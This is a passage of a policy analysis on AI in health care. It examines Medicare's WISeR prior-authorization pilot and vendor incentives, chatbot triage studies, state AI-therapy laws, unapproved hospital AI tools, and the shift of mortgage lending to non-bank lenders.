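Medicare let AI take part in tens of thousands of decisions about older people's care in the nine months that Utah's AI took to renew fewer than 600 prescriptions. These decisions concern prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before a treatment for the insurer to cover it. Private insurers use it widely, but traditional Medicare, which the federal government runs directly, has mostly let doctors treat patients first and bill afterward. In 2023 it required prior authorization for less than 1% of its spending on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

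In January 2026 CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need advance approval for more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A private technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* cites an estimate that the trial would affect 207,500 patients in its first year.

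CMS announced WISeR only six months before launching it. It could move this quickly because the software is used to decide whether Medicare pays for a treatment, not which treatment a patient should have.

### One request from doctor to decision

Suppose that a doctor in Texas wants to give a patient a steroid injection for back pain. The request goes through the following steps:

1. The doctor's office sends the request to the vendor, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills. It attaches the diagnosis, the patient's history and evidence that simpler treatments have failed.
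2. The vendor's software compares these documents with Medicare's coverage rules.
3. If the request meets the rules, the vendor approves it and issues a tracking number, which the office must put on the bill.
4. If the software does not approve the request, a licensed clinician reviews it. Only a clinician may refuse it.
5. After a refusal, the doctor can submit the request again with more evidence, or treat the patient anyway and appeal if Medicare rejects the bill.

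The vendor is supposed to answer within 72 hours. A doctor may skip the request, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warns that the bill will then go through medical review before any payment. The doctor would have done the work without knowing whether Medicare would pay for it.

The software has much more autonomy to approve requests than to deny them. In Oklahoma, the vendor Humata Health uses AI that can only approve requests and passes every other case to a clinician (HIT Consultant, 2025). Cohere Health, the vendor in Texas, told the state's doctors that it approves most online requests in real time (Texas Medical Association, *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*). When it approves a request automatically, the software is close to an autonomous agent, because it reads the file, applies the rules and issues the approval by itself.

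### How the vendors earn money

CMS pays each vendor a share of the money Medicare saves, up to 20% according to *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed to obtain records about the programme. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports a finding by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that CMS calculates the payment from "requests that did not result in a paid claim." The vendor therefore earns nothing from an approved injection. The regional contractors have no such stake, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

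CMS also scores vendors on speed and accuracy, but EFF found in the programme's reporting guide that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. If an injection costs Medicare $1,000 and the vendor's share is 20%, each refusal that stands earns the vendor $200, or $180 after the largest deduction. The vendor could make up the difference with about 11% more such refusals.

A successful appeal costs the vendor more, because it then loses the whole $200. But this deters wrongful refusals only if patients appeal. In Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, more than 75% of appeals succeed but 82% of people do not appeal, according to *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026). At those rates, a vendor would lose its payment for only about 14% of refusals. The vendor also loses its payment if a doctor successfully resubmits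 the request, so a wrongful refusal is profitable only if both the doctor and patient give up.

Clinicians who review requests for a WISeR vendor have a reason to be strict, unlike Doctronic's reviewing doctors in Utah, who had a reason to be lenient with the company's AI.

### What the released records show

CMS did not answer EFF's request for records in time, so EFF sued in March 2026. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October.

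According to the September records, the start was rushed. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, told CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. It wrote that because CMS would not postpone the launch, "auto-affirming is the only path available." Some features were still unfinished in April. Several vendors often missed the 72-hour limit, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

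The October release includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson describes the letters and the replies.

| Vendor | Problem that CMS raised | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical faults and a late start, and said clinical review was unaffected |
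| Virtix Health, Washington | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its website for requests was not working by an extended deadline | None in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. It later demanded one from Virtix for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

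Most of these failures had little to do with the AI's judgement. PYMNTS reports that in Arizona, for example, doctors who had approval still went unpaid because the tracking number often arrived days later. CMS chose not to delay the program, though a few months of trial runs with real doctors' offices would probably have exposed such faults before any patient had to wait.

### How often clinicians overruled the software

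The best-known figures about WISeR are approval rates of 62% and 84% in Texas, but published accounts differ on what they measure. Both figures come from a *Washington Post* report of March 2026, months before EFF published any records. According to PYMNTS and EFF's complaint, Cohere approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after its physicians had reviewed them. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) instead presents the figures as a comparison involving requests that the AI had denied.

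If clinicians had approved 84% of the requests that the AI turned down, the overall approval rate would be 62% + 0.84 × 38%, or about 94%. EFF cited the figures to show that Texas approved a smaller share of requests than Medicare Advantage, which approves about 92%. The figures support that argument only if 84% is the final approval rate.

Out of every 100 requests, the first step approved 62, and clinician review raised the total to 84. If both percentages describe the same requests, clinicians approved 22 of the remaining 38, reversing about 58% of the machine's non-approvals.

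This is good evidence that Cohere's clinicians were not simply confirming the software's output. It does not mean that the software was wrong 58% of the time, because a system that approves only clear cases, as Humata's does, is supposed to pass doubtful ones to a person. Some doctors may also have sent missing documents between the two steps. Without the clinicians, another 22 patients in every 100 would have gone without approval.

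The figures also do not show whether the last 16 refusals were correct. A clinician who knows that the software did not approve a request may look harder for a reason to refuse it. To test this, CMS could have independent doctors judge a sample of refused and approved requests without knowing the outcome. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is a poor substitute because its 92% approval rate includes partial approvals and covers all kinds of care, while WISeR covers only services that CMS already suspected were overused.

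Approval rates also differ widely between vendors. Innovaccer told the Ohio State Medical Association (2026) that it was approving about 80% of cases, apparently not counting those it dismissed as outside the programme. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. The figures cover different periods and perhaps different mixes of services, but a gap this large suggests that a patient's chances of approval depend partly on the vendor. Both companies had to have a clinician review every refusal, so requiring clinician review does not by itself make decisions consistent.

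The value of clinician review depends on how carefully the clinician looks at each request. KFF Health News cites a 2023 ProPublica investigation, which found that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request over two months. Cigna says it does not use AI to deny care and that the process was simple software to speed up payments. Several states have passed laws on how private insurers use AI in these decisions. Arizona requires medical directors to use independent judgement, and Maryland and Nebraska forbid refusals based solely on AI. A reviewer who spends a second on each file might satisfy a ban on decisions made solely by AI, but could hardly exercise independent judgement.

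### Fewer procedures and longer waits

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effect on care in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, summarises the results:

| Services | Change in WISeR states | Change in other states |
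|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the programme | −22% | −4% |
| Services that CMS planned to include but left out | −2% | +5% |

Relative to other states, injections fell by about 15% and the other listed services by about 20%. The services that CMS left out showed no significant change, so WISeR probably caused the drop. The records also include patients outside traditional Medicare, so the effect on patients WISeR covers may be larger. The drop faded in the second quarter, perhaps because doctors learned what evidence the vendors wanted, or because patients eventually had treatments they had postponed.

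*Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop*, from the University of Minnesota, acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they did not get. If most of the missing injections would have been useless, patients avoided needless procedures and Medicare saved money, but otherwise patients stayed in pain.

Some patients waited longer for care. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. A report by the office of Sen. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposes the programme, describes a man named Edgerly whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. He offered to pay for an injection himself, but the provider refused while its appeal was pending. He got approval more than seven weeks after first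 applying, and could walk again after the injection. This single case cannot show how common such delays are.

The same report quotes Andrew Jones, the head of a Washington health system, who fears that patients will turn to painkillers that are "harmful and addictive long-term." That would be risk displacement caused by prior authorization. Researchers could look for it by comparing opioid prescriptions in the six states with those elsewhere.

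### The agency's defence and the fight in Congress

CMS argues that Medicare wastes money on care that does not help patients, citing an estimate that waste makes up about a quarter of American health spending. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS Innovation Center, which runs the trial, said that paying for inappropriate care is "just not something we should accept as Americans." He expected approval rates to differ from Medicare Advantage's at first. CMS says that clinicians make every decision not to pay, and that it adjusts vendors' pay for quality and takes corrective action when they perform poorly. It planned to start exempting doctors in July if vendors approved at least 90% of their requests.

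The letters partly support this defence, because CMS challenged vendors within weeks. But it had to challenge four of the six in the first three months, and the largest quality deduction is too small to offset the gain from refusing more requests.

Opponents in Congress have tried several ways to end the programme. Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* describes a House bill from December 2025, the Ban AI Denials in Medicare Act, which would stop CMS from testing WISeR or any other model that brings prior authorization into traditional Medicare. In May 2026 the GAO found that CMS should have submitted WISeR to Congress for review before it took effect. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for the programme, but the bill stalled. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare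 prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that in July the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a repeal resolution.

WISeR is still running under a stopgap spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and the next spending law could end its funding. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and a task force of House Democrats has recommended ending the program.

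### Why the legal category mattered more than the harm

A program that checks requests against payment rules most likely counts as administrative software, which the FDA does not review as a device. The doctor can still legally give the treatment, so the vendor also avoids the licensing problem that Doctronic needed a contract with Utah to solve. Federal disclosure duties for predictive tools apply only to certified health record software, and they are about to end. EFF says little is known about how the vendors' AI works or what data the companies trained it on.

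The maker of IDx-DR had to test its eye software on 900 people before selling it. Utah had doctors check every early renewal, and the patients had chosen to use the service. In WISeR, two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and doctors in the six states could not opt out.

Whether the lighter regulatory treatment is justified depends on the number of decisions as well as the harm from each error. A wrongful refusal of a steroid injection usually does less damage than a wrong renewal of a heart drug. But if a hypothetical 5% of those 20,000 refusals were wrong, 1,000 patients would have waited for care they needed or gone without it.

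The AI's regulatory category would probably also stay the same if the program covered higher-stakes services. A June 2025 CMS planning document that EFF obtained lists services the agency might add in later years, including cancer treatment, air ambulances and MRI scans. If CMS adds MRI scans, AI that helps decide whether Medicare pays for one probably will not need FDA authorization, although AI that helps a radiologist read one still will.

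## Consumer chatbots and unapproved staff tools: does demand move around the rules?

People with a health question can easily avoid regulated AI by asking a general chatbot that no health regulator has examined, unlike doctors in the six WISeR states, who cannot avoid the AI that reviews their requests. Hospital staff can also turn to a general chatbot if their employer has not approved a suitable tool. Strict rules on medical AI may therefore move risk to these chatbots.

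Surveys clearly show that people use unregulated tools for health, but the argument that they do so because regulation delayed better tools is much harder to establish.

### How many people ask chatbots about health

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 American adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. In a smaller KFF poll in late February, 32% had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. In that poll, 29% had asked about physical health and 16% about mental health (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026).

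Most people still rely on professionals for health information. PBS cites a Pew survey in which about 20% of adults got it from chatbots at least sometimes, while about 85% got it from health care providers.

Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports a much larger figure from OpenAI, of about 40 million American adults using its health product every day. That is hard to believe, because it would be about half of all the adults who ask any AI about health in a month. The figure more likely counts people worldwide who ask ordinary ChatGPT about health.

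### ChatGPT Health and the rules that apply to it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. American users can connect their medical records so that its answers take their history into account. According to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, the company first offered it to a small group of early users and excluded the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

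Federal rules on access to records make such a product easier to build, because a hospital cannot charge for electronic access by someone the patient has designated. The FDA's device rules affect it much less. A company can try to avoid device review by offering information and disclaiming diagnosis and treatment, and the exemption for wellness products gives it another way to avoid review.

The approach in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI would rank some of this advice as high-risk, such as whether chest pain needs emergency care. But for now, a company can improve and sell a consumer chatbot without waiting for regulatory review.

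### People do worse than the chatbots they use

A chatbot's user may end up with the wrong answer even when the chatbot can produce the right one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

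The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, and mostly relied on a web search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a step on the scale and named the conditions they had considered.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
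| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds that chatbot users had of naming a relevant condition, and did so in a little under half of its answers. Chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing the level of care, but only 43% of all those answers were right. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

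GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 66% when conversing with people, partly because they left things out. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

The second loss came when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of which were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. By contrast, KFF found that 69% of people who use AI for health every month are confident they can tell true information from false.

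Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a topic while the people using it scored below 20%. Patients simulated by another language model also did better than real people. The FDA's proposed competency assessment begins with tests that involve no real patients, so a company could pass that stage with a product that ordinary people cannot use well.

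All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. But the older models could already identify the relevant conditions, so greater knowledge alone would not have helped much with that task. Improvement there would require better questions from the model and a main recommendation that is harder to miss. The models had more room to improve on the level of care, which they got right only 56% of the time by themselves. The participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are really ill may describe their illness more fully.

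### How often ChatGPT Health underrates an emergency

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the consumer product itself, but without human users. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 fields of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, producing 960 answers. In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. These included cases of impending respiratory failure and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

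The product also often erred in the other direction, recommending too much care in 64.8% of cases where people could safely have treated themselves at home. Warnings about suicide sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear in higher-risk ones. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) adds that the product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but was much more likely to recommend less urgent care if the case description played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). The summary seems to give 35% and 48% as error rates for non-urgent and emergency cases, but these are probably the shares the product got right, because each adds up to 100% with the corresponding failure rate.

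The 52% may be based on very few emergencies. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later test of medical chatbots, gives the exact rate as 51.6%, which matches 33 failures in 64 answers. If so, the researchers used only four clear emergencies, each in 16 versions, and one more case could change the rate a lot.

Another criticism is that the test format causes some of the measured failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes this argument and uses 17 scenarios to compare examination-style prompts with messages like those a patient might send. The features it examined separately included a forced choice between four letters, a limit of 150 words and a ban on clarifying questions, which prevents a chatbot from asking, for example, whether a patient with asthma is struggling to speak.

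The objection is reasonable, but the researchers tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. Messages that researchers write in a patient's style may also be easier to answer than real ones, as simulated patients' messages were in Bean and colleagues' trial. The 52% figure is therefore a reason for concern about the product as it was in early 2026, but a poor estimate of how often it fails real patients.

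How many errors of each kind the chatbot makes depends on who uses it. Suppose 1,000 people consult it, of whom 10 have an emergency and 600 could treat themselves at home. At the tested rates, it would underrate about 5 emergencies and send about 390 people for care they did not need. Unnecessary visits can also harm other patients by crowding emergency departments and delaying treatment.

None of these studies counted injuries. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, notes the same limitation in an earlier test, in which expert and lay reviewers both accepted only 31% of 94 answers from ChatGPT-4. That test measured misleading answers, but not how often people then got the wrong diagnosis or waited too long for treatment. An accuracy score therefore doesn't show how often a chatbot harms people in real use. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director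 Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, also considers performance in real situations the decisive test, and thinks human clinicians still have the advantage there.

### State limits on AI therapy

Some states have tried to keep AI out of psychotherapy. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, a year later. The Assembly voted 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

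Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) explains what the final bill would have done. Without a licensed professional's review and approval, AI could not have:

- made therapeutic decisions;
- held therapeutic conversations with patients;
- produced assessments, diagnoses, recommendations or treatment plans;
- detected emotions or mental states;
- decided how urgently someone needed care, or screened people for illness.

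Under the bill's exceptions, AI could have talked to patients by itself if the FDA had authorized it for that purpose and it followed federal privacy law. It could also have scored a standard questionnaire and sent the result to a professional, but it could not have interpreted the score.

TechNet, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, objected that the bill put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of screening tools when there were too few mental health workers. The objection has some force, because requiring a professional's approval makes professionals' time the rate limiter. The supporters had commercial interests too. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists associations of psychologists and family therapists among the sponsors, and their members compete with AI therapy.

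Such a law could shift risk to general chatbots if people who cannot get an AI therapist confide in them instead. SB 903 dealt with the use of AI in psychotherapy services, so most of its limits would probably not have applied to a chatbot that nobody offers as therapy. That chatbot might also be worse at helping people with depression than a product designed and tested for them.

California has separate rules for some of these substitutes. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* describes SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is AI if users might otherwise be misled, and must have procedures to prevent harm. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that SB 1119, signed in September 2026, adds independent child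 safety audits. It also allows lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm from a violation, or by parents on their behalf. If these laws make companion chatbots safer, they reduce the harm from displacement even when just as many people switch to them.

Illinois could provide a good test of how many people turn to general chatbots when a law restricts therapy apps. Researchers could compare it before and after August 2025 with similar states, possibly including California because of the veto. The law worked as its supporters hoped if people stopped using therapy apps and saw therapists more often, but it moved the risk elsewhere if they took the same problems to general chatbots. Downloads and insurance claims would show part of this, but the chatbot companies hold the records of what people talk about.

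### Tools that hospital staff use without approval

Health workers also use AI that their employers have not approved. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells reference software to hospitals, commissioned a survey of 256 care providers and 262 administrators at American hospitals and health systems in December 2025. Forty percent had come across unauthorized AI tools at work. EMARKETER reports that 17% had used one, and that about one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care.

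A British survey by the same company, described in PharmiWeb's *Wolters Kluwer survey highlights threat of shadow AI in healthcare* (2026), also found that 17% of staff used unapproved tools. Asked why they used such tools, almost half of the respondents cited faster workflows, and one in three said that their employer had no approved tool or that the approved one lacked a function they needed. If that third refers only to people who had used unapproved tools, it amounts to about 6% of everyone surveyed.

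Wolters Kluwer sells the kind of approved software that it recommends as the solution, so it benefits if hospitals are alarmed. But some staff will not admit in a survey to breaking their employer's rules, so the true share could be higher. The headline figure is also a poor measure of danger, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a child's dose takes a much greater risk than an administrator who uses one to shorten an email.

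The 6% who blame the lack of a suitable approved tool are the best direct evidence of displacement in these surveys, but the approval they lacked was their employer's. A hospital may be slow to approve tools because it has no money, its technology staff are busy, or its lawyers worry about privacy and liability. Only the lawyers' worries come from the compliance regime. Faster FDA work would not remove the caution found in another survey cited by EMARKETER, in which about 80% of health care executives were starting to introduce AI or cautiously evaluating it, and just 10% were pursuing it aggressively.

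### Did regulation send people to these tools?

The reasons patients give for using chatbots have little to do with delayed products. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that most users wanted quick advice. According to *CARE-Bench*, 41% of users told KFF that a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Another 19% gave the cost of a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider.

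These answers are compatible with displacement but do not establish it. Someone who cannot afford a doctor might have used a cheap, regulated agent if one had existed, but would not mention that in a survey if they had never heard of such a thing. They might also have preferred the free chatbot anyway. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) attributes the use of AI for mental health to an overburdened care system and the spread of AI tools, both of which would exist even if medical AI were approved without delay.

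KFF found that 31% of adults use social media for health information every month, about the same share as use AI. Among all who use it for this purpose, including those who do so less than monthly, 17% gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason, about the same as for AI. Regulators are not keeping a safer kind of social media off the market, so convenience and poor access to doctors can evidently produce this much use on their own.

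Utah's experience is also weak evidence against a large effect. Making a regulated agent legal there did not by itself attract many users. Doctronic's supervised AI received 2,317 requests for prescription renewals in nine months, while about 700,000 of Utah's roughly 2.5 million adults ask AI about health every month, if they resemble other Americans. The evidence is weak because a service that renews a fixed list of drugs cannot replace a chatbot that answers any question. A broader service might have drawn more people away.

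The case for displacement is stronger for companies than for patients. A developer can spend years and large sums on authorization, or reach the same people at once with a product that it describes as information. Few developers have a reason to seek authorization while they can do the latter. Patients then use the unreviewed product because it is the one available, without having decided to avoid regulation. This plausibly explains why consumer chatbots spread so much faster than authorized ones, but confirming it would take evidence about companies' decisions. General chatbots also have many other uses, so companies would probably have built them whatever the FDA did.

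To test the effect on users, researchers need places that got a regulated tool at different times. A hospital group could run such a test cheaply by giving an approved AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of its wards first and using network records to count visits to unapproved chatbots from every ward. If visits fell sharply only in the wards with the approved tool, staff had been using the others because they lacked it. If visits hardly changed, staff preferred the unapproved tools for some other reason. To study patients, a state that authorizes a new AI service could release it county by county and survey residents about which tools they use for the same task. The share who switch would then replace a guess in the break-even calculation.

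### People who would otherwise have had no care

The usual defence of consumer chatbots is that many users would otherwise get no help. *California State Senate Approves Legislation to Protect Against Dangerous AI Therapy Products*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, itself says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. For someone in such an area, a chatbot that makes more mistakes than a therapist may still be better than months on a waiting list.

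The national figures suggest this is true of a minority of users. If 32% of adults ask chatbots about health in a year and 19% of those do so largely because of cost, that is about 6% of adults, or 16 million people. Adding those who have no regular provider would raise the number, but the two groups overlap. Use is about equally common among richer and poorer Americans, so most users can probably see a doctor if they need to.

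For people with no access to care, Bean and colleagues' control group is a better comparison than a doctor, because it had search engines and its own knowledge, which most of these people would otherwise rely on. The chatbots of 2024 did not make their users' choice of care measurably worse than the control group's, so the trial gives no reason to take them away from people who have nothing better. The chatbots did not improve that choice either, so the trial does not support the claim that they were a form of care. Newer models may improve it, and another trial with real users could establish whether they do.

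The danger is greater for people who can see a doctor and ask a chatbot whether they need to. The 41% who look things up before deciding are in this position. If a chatbot wrongly reassures them during an emergency, they lose care they would otherwise have had. A regulated agent would help this group only if it recognised emergencies more reliably and people chose it over the chatbot already on their phone.

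## Mortgage lending and driverless cars: when activity moved to lighter rules

Nobody has shown how many people use general chatbots for health care because rules held back something better. Shifts of activity to lighter rules are easier to trace in American mortgage lending and driverless cars, because lenders report their loans to the government and crash investigators can reconstruct what a company did. In both cases, companies under lighter rules took on activity that stricter rules had burdened, and some of that activity was automated.

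### From banks to non-banks

A bank can lend out its deposits. A non-bank mortgage lender, which economists also call a shadow bank, borrows money for a few weeks, makes a loan, sells the loan and repays what it borrowed. Most banking regulation does not apply to non-bank lenders.

In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) measured how much mortgage lending moved from banks to non-banks. They used federal records that cover the vast majority of mortgage applications and name each lender, and classified by hand the main lenders, which made up 80% of lending by value in 2010. Non-banks made about 30% of mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which serves people with low credit scores, their share rose from about 45% to 75%.

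In the study, a non-bank counted as a "fintech" lender if nearly the whole application took place online without involving anyone from the company. At Quicken Loans, for example, software could approve an applicant and fix the interest rate, and the borrower first met a loan officer when signing the final papers. Such software comes close to being an autonomous agent. Fintech lenders' share of all mortgages grew from about 3% to 12%.

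None of the largest banks lent this way. Senior bankers told the researchers they hesitated to automate because their computer systems were old and they feared scrutiny after the "robo-signing" scandals, in which bank staff had signed foreclosure papers without checking them. A few conversations are weak evidence, but they suggest regulation slowed automation inside banks while automation spread outside them.

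### How much of the shift regulation explains

After the 2007–2009 financial crisis, four changes made mortgages less attractive to banks. For each change, Buchak and colleagues compared counties whose banks were more exposed with counties whose banks were less exposed, weighting each bank by its share of the county's 2008 lending. The last column shows how much more the non-bank share rose in a county with one standard deviation more exposure.

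| Change | Why it burdened banks | Extra rise in non-bank share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher capital requirements | Banks had to fund more of their lending with their owners' money | 3.4 points |
| New treatment of servicing rights | The right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee became costlier for a bank to hold | 1.9 points |
| Lawsuits over earlier mortgages | 98% of the large suits targeted banks | 2.0 points |
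| Closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision | Stricter agencies took over from a lax regulator | 1.2 points |

The average rise across counties was about 20 points. The timing also fits, since the non-bank share in the most exposed fifth of counties jumped in 2011, when the thrift office closed, and in 2013, when regulators finalised the servicing rule.

The capital result is harder to interpret. Banks that lost the most in the crisis had to rebuild the most capital, but they might have cut lending even without a new rule because of those losses. The researchers also used banks' losses from 2006 to 2008 to predict how much capital they would rebuild. This helps rule out changes in borrowers' demand as the explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the losses.

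To divide the growth between regulation and technology, the researchers built a model in which borrowers choose a lender by its interest rate and its quality, including convenience. Nobody can observe the regulatory burden directly, so the model infers it. Let γ be the chance that a bank is able to lend to a borrower who would choose it, with γ = 1 in 2008. For each later year,

log γ = α(*r*_b − *r*_n) + log(*s*_b / *s*_n) + *q*_n

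where *r*_b and *r*_n are the interest rates of banks and ordinary non-banks, *s*_b and *s*_n are the market shares of a typical lender of each kind, α is borrowers' sensitivity to price, and *q*_n is the quality of ordinary non-banks relative to banks, which the model holds fixed. Suppose that a typical bank had twice the share of a typical non-bank in 2008 and the same share in 2015, with no difference in interest rates in either year. The model would then conclude that regulation stopped banks from making half of the loans they would otherwise have made.

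The researchers next ran the model with one change at a time. With tighter regulation but no improvement in online lending, non-banks would have gained about 12 percentage points of market share. With better technology but no tighter regulation, they would have gained about 6. The total gain was about 20 points, so regulation explains roughly 60% of it and technology 30%. An earlier draft by Buchak and colleagues put the split at 55% and 35%.

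The 60% is probably an upper estimate, because the model attributes to regulation anything that made banks lose share without changing their prices or the relative quality of their service. Sarto and Wang (2023) identify low interest rates as one such cause. Cheap deposits give banks a large advantage when rates are high, but little when rates are near zero, as they were for most of this period. Banks then earned less, closed branches and lost share to non-banks.

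Some of the growth in non-banks' share since 2008 was a recovery, because many non-banks failed in the crisis and their share that year was unusually low. Experts told the GAO, Congress's auditor, that banks' share had been historically high just after the crisis (*Nonbank Mortgage Companies*, 2026). Even so, the county comparisons and their timing make it hard to argue that regulation had no effect.

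### Whether the loans that moved were worse

Borrowers got much the same loan from a non-bank as from a bank. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them to investors. Among the standard loans they bought, average interest rates at banks and non-banks differed by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Fintech lenders charged 0.13 percentage points more than banks, so their customers were apparently paying for convenience.

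Buchak and colleagues found that non-bank loans were slightly more likely to default. They compared similar borrowers in the same postal area and quarter, and counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 60 days behind within two years. Non-banks had about two more defaults for every 10,000 loans (0.02 percentage points).

The gap was larger among FHA loans. A *Los Angeles Times* analysis of loans made between October 2013 and September 2015, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin's *Weighing risk, rewards of nonbank lenders*, found that 1.1% of non-bank loans were seriously delinquent, compared with 0.9% of bank loans. In the Los Angeles Times' *After subprime collapse, nonbank lenders again dominate riskier mortgages* (2015), lenders replied that firms differed widely. Stearns Lending, a non-bank, had a delinquency rate of 0.8%, slightly below the bank average.

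The government had sued banks partly to stop reckless FHA lending, and many banks then left that market. Hogan (2024), in *Bank Exits Didn’t Improve FHA Underwriting Quality*, reports a study that found these exits had no discernible effect on how carefully lenders vetted FHA borrowers. The lawsuits therefore seem to have changed who made the loans more than how risky they were.

### Where the risk went

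The larger danger is that the lenders themselves fail. Non-banks fund their loans with "warehouse" credit lines, mostly from banks, so banks still finance many of the mortgages they no longer make. A non-bank with a hypothetical $100 million line that sells each loan after a month can lend $1.2 billion a year. If the bank cancels the line in a downturn, new lending stops almost at once, because the company has no deposits to use instead. The bank holds the unsold mortgages as collateral, which limits its loss, but GAO notes that many non-banks use the same warehouse lenders, so trouble at one company could spread to others.

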